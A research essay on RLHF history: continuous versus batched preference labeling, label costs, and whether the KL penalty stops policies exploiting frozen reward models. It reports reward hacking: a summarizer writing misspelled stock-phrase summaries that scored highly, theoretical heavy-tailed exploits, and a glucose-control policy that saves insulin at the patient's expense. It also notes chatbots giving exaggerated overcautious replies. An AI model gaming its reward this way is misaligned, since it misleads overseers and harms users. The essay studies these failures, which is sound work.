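The chatbots trained on a reward computed from recorded conversations, not on a reward model fitted to comparisons. Böhm and colleagues also used a fixed reward, which they learned from existing ratings of human-written summaries and of summaries by four other systems. They then trained new summarizers on it.

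The only comparisons between collecting new labels during training and keeping the reward fixed come from games and robot simulations, which had no KL penalty, and from the 2019 runs, which had one. Jaques and colleagues tested chatbots with and without the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues varied its strength, both with a fixed reward. None of these papers tested the penalty's effect while people kept labeling. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model without the penalty, but its reward came from the fixed review classifier.

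The effect of continuous labels without the penalty is hard to guess. People might have rejected the repetitive gibberish that the policy produced for the classifier, but most questions during training showed four responses from the same policy. Once all four were gibberish, people could only choose the best of them, and their answers would not have taught the reward model to prefer ordinary sentences. The progress questions would have given people a better option because they included two of the original model's responses.

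Simulated labels would have made this test affordable. The researchers had already trained a smaller GPT-2 using the review classifier in place of human labelers, with five runs per setting. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated labels, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. But all the runs used the KL penalty, with a target of 8 nats.

### Could the penalty stand in for new labels?

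If the penalty can substitute for new labels, new labels should help less when the penalty is present. Testing this requires measuring their benefit on the same task with and without the penalty. The 2019 experiment measured it only with the penalty. The Atari experiments measured it without the penalty, but they also used agents with no language pretraining and much smaller reward models, so any of these changes could explain a difference between the two sets of results.

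The most direct test would compare continuous labeling without a KL penalty to one-time labeling with the penalty. None of the papers in the table includes this comparison.

The summarization results are some evidence that the penalty doesn't fully replace continuous relabeling. New labels appeared to help even with the penalty, although the gain may be partly noise or better imitation of the labelers' shortcut. A larger β might have narrowed the gap by keeping the policy closer to the responses people had labeled, but it would also have limited improvement. The researchers used only one β for each dataset.

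The style results are consistent with the KL penalty substituting for continuous relabeling, but they don't establish it. The penalty may have kept the policy writing text to which the original labels still applied, or 5,000 labels may have been enough to teach a pretrained model to recognize cheerful text of almost any kind. Removing the penalty would not cleanly separate these explanations, because the researchers also relied on it to keep the text coherent.

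## What labels cost, and the move to batches

When OpenAI's researchers switched to batches in 2020, they didn't collect fewer labels, and they spent a lot of time on each one, so saving human time doesn't seem to explain why they gave up continuous relabeling. Still, a person who can judge a game clip in seconds may need minutes for a summary, and a large language model ties up far more hardware than an Atari agent does while training is paused for labels.

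### Seconds per clip, minutes per summary

In the 2017 experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine with one GPU and cost about $25. Since labels and computing already cost about the same, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

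Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries in 2020 and report that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours", but they give no exact figure. The estimates in this table assume 2,000 to 5,000 hours and, to keep the comparison simple, the same minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

| | Atari agent, 2017 | Summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,000 | 64,832 |
| Labeling time | About 5 hours | 2,000 to 5,000 hours (assumed) |
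| Time per comparison | 3 to 5 seconds | 2 to 5 minutes (estimate) |
| Wages at $7.25 an hour | $36 | $14,500 to $36,000 (estimate) |
| Training the policy | One GPU for a day | About 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model |

By this estimate, a summary comparison took at least 20 times as long as a clip comparison, and the total wage bill was 400 to 1,000 times as large. Computing costs rose steeply too. At the 2017 price of $25 a day, 320 GPU-days would cost $8,000, and newer GPUs probably cost more. The labels were also used for several training runs, while the 320 GPU-days cover only one. These figures therefore don't show that labels became more expensive relative to computing.

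A summary takes longer to judge than a 1.7-second clip of Pong, where the labeler only has to see who missed the ball. To judge a summary, the labeler first has to read the source. The Reddit posts ran to as many as 512 tokens, or nearly 400 words, which take more than a minute and a half to read at an ordinary speed. The labeler then has to check two summaries against the post and decide, for instance, whether a missing detail is worse than a small error.

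Extra labels also brought diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. Collecting another 65,000 comparisons would have taken thousands more hours of work and raised accuracy less than doubling the model's size.

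### Hardware that waits for people

With continuous relabeling, the policy can't train faster than people can label its outputs. This hardly mattered in 2017, when an idle machine cost about a dollar an hour and one person could almost have labeled fast enough for a day-long run.

Waiting for labels would have been expensive at the scale of 2020. Suppose 25 people had labeled full time, for 1,000 hours a week in total. They would have needed two to five weeks to label the whole training set, while 320 GPU-days of training takes five days on 64 GPUs. If the run had to wait for every label, those GPUs would have been idle for 9 to 30 days, wasting roughly two to six times the computing used for training. These staffing and hardware numbers are hypothetical, and more labelers or fewer GPUs would reduce the waste. Developers could also lend idle GPUs to other projects, but they would need the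 GPUs back whenever labels arrived.

Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 questions queued in their 2019 system so that labelers wouldn't run out of work, but a longer queue means that labelers judge responses from an older version of the policy.

The label counts also leave out the test questions that Scale AI used to screen its freelancers and the answers it discarded. Ziegler and colleagues note that this extra work could easily exceed the labeling needed for a short run, but was modest in longer runs.

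With batches, people judge responses that a policy has already generated, and the GPUs start training only when the labels are ready, so labeling and training can each run at their own speed.

### Four generations of reward models

Although Stiennon and colleagues called their method "offline", they repeatedly sent labelers large batches of comparisons and trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected so far.

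Adding up the counts they published for each pair of sources gives the following totals:

| Generation | New comparisons | Total so far | New comparisons that include a PPO-trained policy's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0% |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | 0% |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | 50% |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | 69% |

Over the whole project, 63% of comparisons included only summaries written by supervised models or people. Another 14% included a summary that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, but none from a PPO policy. The remaining 23% included at least one PPO summary.

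The late batches included summaries from policies that had moved far from the supervised model. Nearly half of the fourth generation's new labels compared two summaries from the same PPO policy, either one 9.4 nats from the supervised model or one 19 nats from it. The final policies were 18 nats away for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. The reward model had therefore been trained on summaries from policies about as far from the supervised model as those later optimized against it, though policies at the same distance can write quite different summaries.

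It is unclear from the project how much these later labels helped, because the researchers also improved their training settings and cleaned their data between generations. The new labels might explain little of any improvement in the policies. The researchers chose which policies to sample by what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan, and thought a simpler procedure would probably work as well.

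### Teaching people to judge summaries

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few labelers. They then wrote instructions and hired a larger group through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

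Before reading the Reddit post, labelers wrote down what they understood each summary to mean. This step exposed problems that a direct comparison could miss, since someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. The labelers then read the post and recorded their preference on a nine-point confidence scale.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show labelers where they differed from others. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on video calls. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, and dismissed the weakest performers.

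Labelers' standards can also shift over months of work, and new hires may judge differently. To detect this, most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. If labelers had begun choosing one kind more often, their standards would probably have changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

### Did the labels improve?

On summaries from the smaller supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The difference is within the margin of error, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

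The 2019 figures look much lower, but labelers then chose among four responses instead of two, so chance agreement was 25% instead of 50%. A rough correction is to calculate how far each figure lies between chance and perfect agreement:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | 38%, corrected to 17% | 77%, corrected to 54% |
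| Two researchers | 61%, corrected to 48% | 73%, corrected to 46% |

The corrected figures are still not fully comparable, because the summaries came from different models and the 2020 figures exclude cases where either person had no preference. But agreement among researchers was similar in both years, while labeler agreement rose from well below that level to about the same level.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from batches, because Stiennon and colleagues began working closely with labelers at the same time. Batches gave the researchers time to check answers before training on them, but better instructions, paid training for labelers and a chat room could also have helped in a continuous system.

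Labeling summaries from the trained policies remained difficult. When both summaries came from the same PPO policy, the least proficient labelers' agreement with the researchers fell to about 65%, which was also about how often the researchers agreed with each other. Relabeling depends most on these comparisons, and each one provides less reliable information than a comparison between a good summary and a poor one.

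In 2019, labelers strongly favored simple copying on Reddit posts, but with more careful labeling in 2020, it did poorly. On news articles, however, labelers still rated an article's first three sentences above the human-written summary.

The researchers examined a sample of the news ratings and generally agreed with them. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had favored the copied sentences over the human-written summary by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information not in the article. Some of what looked like careless labeling in 2019 may therefore have been a reasonable reaction to poor reference summaries.

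### InstructGPT's three datasets

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with contractors who worked on the project full time. The contractors judged a much wider range of tasks than summarization. The researchers tested whether candidates could recognize sensitive content and whether the candidates' rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

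| Stage of training | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Submitted by customers | What labelers provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The PPO stage used new customer prompts without any human labels. The reward model scored all 256,000 responses that each policy wrote during training.

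Rankings made labeling faster. Four responses form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so the reward-model prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers discarded ties. Suppose reading a prompt takes a minute and judging each response takes 30 seconds. Labeling two responses would then take two minutes and produce one comparison, while labeling nine would take five and a half minutes and produce 36, or about 9 seconds per comparison.

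Those 36 comparisons contain less information than 36 separate questions would. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised policies, and some came from PPO policies. Ouyang and colleagues write that developers can repeat reward-model and policy training, labeling outputs from the current best policy each time. But they don't give the share of comparisons from PPO policies or the number of rounds they completed, so InstructGPT's relabeling is much harder to reconstruct than the 2020 summarizers' relabeling.

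Most of the prompts for the reward model were requests that customers had sent to early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI trained the first version on instructions that labelers had written, because customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, and released it in early 2021. The developers were therefore updating their data in response to models they had already trained, even without labeling during a run.

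### Was cost the reason?

The stated reasons for moving to batches were label quality and the difficulty of running and debugging a continuous system. Stiennon and colleagues presented the move as a way to improve their data quality. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned that human data is expensive, but not as a reason for the change.

The label counts are also evidence that the move to batches wasn't simply an attempt to save money on labels. The largest continuous runs of 2019 used 60,000 labels per task, and the 2020 project used almost 65,000 on Reddit summaries alone. Stiennon and colleagues described their collection procedure as expensive compared with earlier work, and it also took a lot of the researchers' own time.

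Cost also influenced how many labels each comparison received. Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for only one so they could cover more comparisons, although a majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Ouyang and colleagues also used one labeler for most comparisons "for cost reasons", but they considered the total expense modest compared with pretraining. The PPO stage for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

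Even so, cost may have favored batches indirectly, because developers can reuse a stored set of labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes to measure the effects of size and data, and tried between 3 and 10 random seeds when choosing a reward model. They also list six PPO policies, which would have required 360,000 labels if each had needed 60,000 fresh ones during training. A continuous system could reuse some old labels, so this overstates the saving, but repeating an experiment is still cheaper when it needs no new human work.

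Quality and cost are also hard to separate. Careful labels take several minutes and need checking, and pausing training to wait for them ties up expensive hardware. Collecting labels in batches gave labelers time to work carefully without holding up training. Cost was therefore plausibly part of the reason for the change, but that is an inference. The complaints about quality and debugging come from the people who made the change.

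### Human and AI labels in 2026

Companies that train chatbots now spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on human preference data, according to Lambert's textbook. In his example of a smaller contract, the company pays about $500,000 and receives labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the early data because of quality problems and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

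Labeling companies also schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. A developer whose new policy isn't ready may have to keep paying for labels on an older one. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never goes into a final model.

His $500,000 example gives no price per label because it doesn't specify the number of comparisons. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports prices for a simpler task, labeling TikTok comments for hate speech. Human labels cost about 8.3 cents each, and labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents. At the human rate of £9 an hour, or about $12, a summary comparison in 2020, which took an estimated 2 to 5 minutes, would cost roughly 40 cents to $1. An AI label would also cost more for a summary than for a short comment, because the model would have more text to read.

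Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his RLHF course that synthetic data made post-training experiments cheaper and much faster, but only after models as capable as GPT-4 became available. Earlier models were not reliable enough. The lower price has also made it easier to label a policy's new responses during training.

Cheaper labels can have different errors. Manning's preview of the synthetic data chapter in Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not the bias.

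*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that AI judges' preferences differed substantially from people's on long answers with citations. On some data, the AI judges' preferences seemed to depend on superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of a cited source. The researchers suggest letting AI judges open the cited documents, as human judges can, and giving them detailed criteria in fields with established citation rules. Both steps would make each label more expensive.

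## How well the KL penalty prevents exploitation of a frozen reward model

With batched labeling, no new label can correct the reward model while a policy trains against it. If the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, the KL penalty has to limit the damage. Experiments since 2020 show that a strong enough penalty keeps a policy's behavior from getting much worse. In the most controlled of these experiments, though, the penalty had little benefit beyond what ending the training run sooner would have achieved.

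### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL coefficients against an earlier version of their reward model, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As weaker penalties let the policies move further from the supervised model, the reward model predicted that labelers would like the summaries even more, but they liked them less. Eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

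The published examples of overoptimized summaries come from a policy 250 nats from the supervised model. The project's final policies were 14 and 18 nats away. For a 48-token summary, roughly the maximum length, 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, so each token was typically about 180 times as likely under the overoptimized policy as under the supervised model.

The policy had found a summary template that scored well with almost any content. Its summary of a Reddit post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and a roommate's rent used many of the same phrases in the same order. The researchers point out that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

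Tests on ordinary text did little to predict this. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the model was biased toward length. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. This bias is consistent with the length of the overoptimized summaries, but it can't explain their misspellings or stock phrases.

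The learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, which measures word overlap. The researchers drew many summaries from the supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on each measure. As they drew more, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

### Two reward models from one dataset

Asking people to judge a policy at many points in training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one and scored its responses with the other. If the policy exploits an error that only the first model makes, its score rises on that model but not on the second.

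The two reward models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The scores eventually diverged for policies of all seven sizes tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

This test can't detect errors that both reward models share. If labelers tend to prefer long answers even when short ones are better, both models learn the same bias from their halves of the data, and both scores rise as the policy's answers get longer. Exploitation may therefore begin before the scores diverge.

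The test also shows very little about the KL penalty, because Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001. Their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points. A gap of 0.1 points between two responses corresponds to people preferring the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. They write that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their results therefore show what happens when a policy trains against a frozen reward model with almost no KL penalty.

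The researchers also saw overoptimization in their chatbots' behavior. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated response, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the labeled data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Their helpfulness scores were still well within the range. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

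For much of training, the reward model's score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain that doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum when the policy is unchanged. The square root is therefore a more natural measure than the divergence itself of how far the policy has moved.

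### A larger reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used this square root, which they call d, to measure how true quality changes during training. Their gold reward came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. That model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against a frozen proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

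For reinforcement learning, the rise and later fall of the gold score closely followed this curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the results for each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first term, αd, represents improvement proportional to distance. The second term grows faster than d, so it eventually outweighs the first.

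Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at a value of d that is e, or about 2.7, times as large. Since the KL divergence is d squared, a policy has lost its whole improvement by the time its divergence is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.2 for β, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
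|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.42 |

The peak depends heavily on the fitted β. In this example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain there from 0.90 to 1.55. In the experiments, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. With a larger proxy, the policy could therefore train for longer and reach a better result before quality declined.

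More labels also helped, but only after the first 2,000 or so comparisons. With fewer than that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the pattern might not hold for much larger policies.

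They attribute most of the decline to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the labeled examples, the proxy could learn to reward length without limit, and a policy trained against it would keep writing longer answers even after extra length stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

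The researchers chose the formula because it fit the data, without deriving it from theory. They think it fails near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They tested a related formula for picking the best of n responses, d × (α − βd), more strictly. They chose it using results for n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

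### A penalty that works like stopping early

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalized runs did not have measurably higher gold scores than unpenalized runs at the same KL divergence, so the penalty did not appear to steer the policy toward better responses. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a larger coefficient only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. The researchers describe the effect as "akin to early stopping".

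The penalized runs had higher proxy scores at a given divergence, which makes sense because the penalized objective favors whatever raises the proxy score most per nat. But their gold scores were no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

Stopping early is still useful. Without a penalty, a run continues past the peak until someone ends it, whereas a suitable penalty makes it settle near the peak. In the invented example, a penalty that holds the policy at 20 nats keeps the full improvement, and one that lets it reach 100 nats loses more than half of it. But developers usually can't see the gold curve, so choosing the coefficient is as hard as choosing when to stop. Both require new human judgments or some other independent measure of quality.

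Comparing policies only at the end of training makes the penalty look much more valuable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. The starting policy scored 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it to 16.8. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, because the unpenalized runs may have gone on too long. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best coefficient using the larger model's scores, and a developer without a gold reward might have chosen a worse one.

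In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, the KL penalty also made a large difference with an ordinary reward model. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model so that it no longer overestimated unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on this version without a KL penalty performed well, including some far from the reference policy. The harm therefore comes from the reward model overrating the responses a distant policy finds, not from the distance itself.

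Gao and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their own result:

- They had seen some evidence that the effect of the penalty could be particularly sensitive to other training settings.
- PPO's limit on step size slows the growth of the KL divergence even when the coefficient is zero. For reasons the researchers could not explain, this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.
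- The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that would not be shared with people.
- The experiment measured only how well the proxies imitated the gold model. Mistakes by human labelers, such as approving a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, had no place in it.

The finding is also limited to a policy's distance from its starting point and its average score. It doesn't rule out other benefits, such as the more stable training that Shah and colleagues observed when their policies learned from responses generated by older versions.

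### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, so they might be expected to avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries. The tests covered models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven KL coefficients, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

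Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the policies were often best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and training on the remaining labels made them worse. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately.

IPO was the most resistant of the three methods to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. DPO's training objective always improves when the policy widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, even if the gap is already large, whereas IPO aims for a gap of a fixed size.

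Gao and colleagues' formula fit these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula, so the results are better evidence for the general shape than for the exact formula.

Response length was a problem here too. Changes in probability depended more on length in smaller models, and in models of every size when the penalty was stronger. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to its starting policy, relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

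These methods fail because probability can shift to responses that nobody compared. A reward model also lacks comparison data for such responses, but it assigns them scores instead of probabilities.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

The experiments measured what typical training runs do, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a small KL divergence can guarantee a good result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The paper's answer depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

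Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Wealth and stock-market returns are heavy-tailed, while heights are light-tailed.

For a simple example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, and that the error is unrelated to quality. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy. Training could produce a policy that gives such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The table shows this policy and two more extreme ones:

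| Errors the policy seeks | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the trained policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | About 15 | 0.02 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | About 15 | 0.002 |

Each policy raises the reward model's score by 15 points with a smaller KL divergence than the one before. True quality doesn't change, because the policy selects responses only for the reward model's errors. For any KL coefficient, some policy of this kind gains far more reward than the KL penalty subtracts. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, and for any target score.

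Large gains in the average score require much more KL divergence when scores are light-tailed than when they are heavy-tailed. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 points requires a KL divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5 nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 points.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Light tails and independence both matter. In one of their examples, a reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so strong optimization produces mediocre responses.

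To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. The score distributions looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

They also used a search algorithm designed for attacking language models to look for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one it found scored only about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average. A policy producing that sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the chatbot would be 13 nats because the chatbot is so unlikely to produce the sequence. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could have missed a worse exploit.

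These findings make Gao and colleagues' results harder to explain. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimization should have kept improving the gold score, but it fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that the features a reward model overrates also tend to make a response worse. The misspelled Reddit summaries fit this description. If Kwa and colleagues are right, heavy tails may become a problem in the future, but something else caused the overoptimization researchers have measured so far.

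There are other reasons to doubt that heavy tails explain much so far. The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference policy, but training may not find them. In a run of two million responses, a policy that still behaves like the reference policy would probably never produce a one-in-a-billion response, so training could not reinforce it. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by limiting the score to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would penalize a stock-trading agent equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

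In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. In its simplest form (order 2), it is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/ρ(y) over the trained policy's responses. The KL divergence instead averages the logarithms of these ratios, which reduces the influence of the largest ones.

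In the table's example, the Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 nats for the first policy to 13.8 for the second and 16.1 for the third as the policies become more extreme, while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far heavy-tailed errors can inflate the score. In their experiments, stronger versions of the Rényi penalty kept the proxy and gold scores closer together than the KL penalty did. They tested rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed and rewards under deliberate attack, so the results show that the penalty works when the problem is present, but they don't show that ordinary reward models have the problem.

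### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is not enough in tasks with many steps, where small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In one of their tests, the policy decides how much insulin to give simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the original, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

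A two-state version of their mathematical counterexample shows how this happens. An agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state that the proxy wrongly rewards. Training raises that chance to 2%, which increases the share of time spent in the bad state over 100 steps from 37% to 57%. If the proxy gives 1 point for each step in the bad state, the agent gains an average of 0.2 points per step. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages only 0.0017 nats per step, so the penalty is tiny unless the coefficient is very large.

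Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state. Comparing only the time spent in the two states gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats, nearly 50 times the average for actions. The researchers prove that penalizing action probabilities with any of a broad family of divergences, including KL, can't guarantee that a higher penalized score means a higher true reward.

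They tested both kinds of penalty in three simulators. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
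| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on actions prevented the collapse in all three simulators, but the policy clearly improved only in traffic control and ended up about where it started in the other two. The penalty on states and actions made the biggest difference in glucose control, where it recovered most of the possible improvement. This penalty is harder to use because developers can't calculate it directly. They have to train another network to tell the two policies' behavior apart, then estimate the divergence from its output.

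Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response to a prompt. The difference matters when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. The single-response experiments of 2019 to 2022 therefore provide little evidence about how well a KL penalty would restrain an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

Their theory also favors another divergence, called chi-squared, over KL. The contribution of a response to the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of π/ρ, while its contribution to the chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. If training makes a response a thousand times as likely, the KL penalty counts this as 6.9 and the chi-squared penalty as about 1,000. With the chi-squared divergence, written χ², they can prove a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

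true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. If r is 0.8 and both the proxy gain and χ² are 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If r is 0.5, with the other values unchanged, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.27.

In the language-model test, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the KL penalty. The KL penalty's results varied between runs by more than this difference, so the chi-squared penalty's advantage is uncertain, though its results were more consistent. The formula also requires an estimate of r, which requires some measure of the true reward.

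### Rewards that a program can check

Many developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the reward by checking, for example, whether an answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, includes a KL penalty, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) found that most such systems still used one. But according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some researchers argued in 2025 that the penalty is unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning and should be dropped. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows such work and mainly sets the penalty's coefficient to zero.

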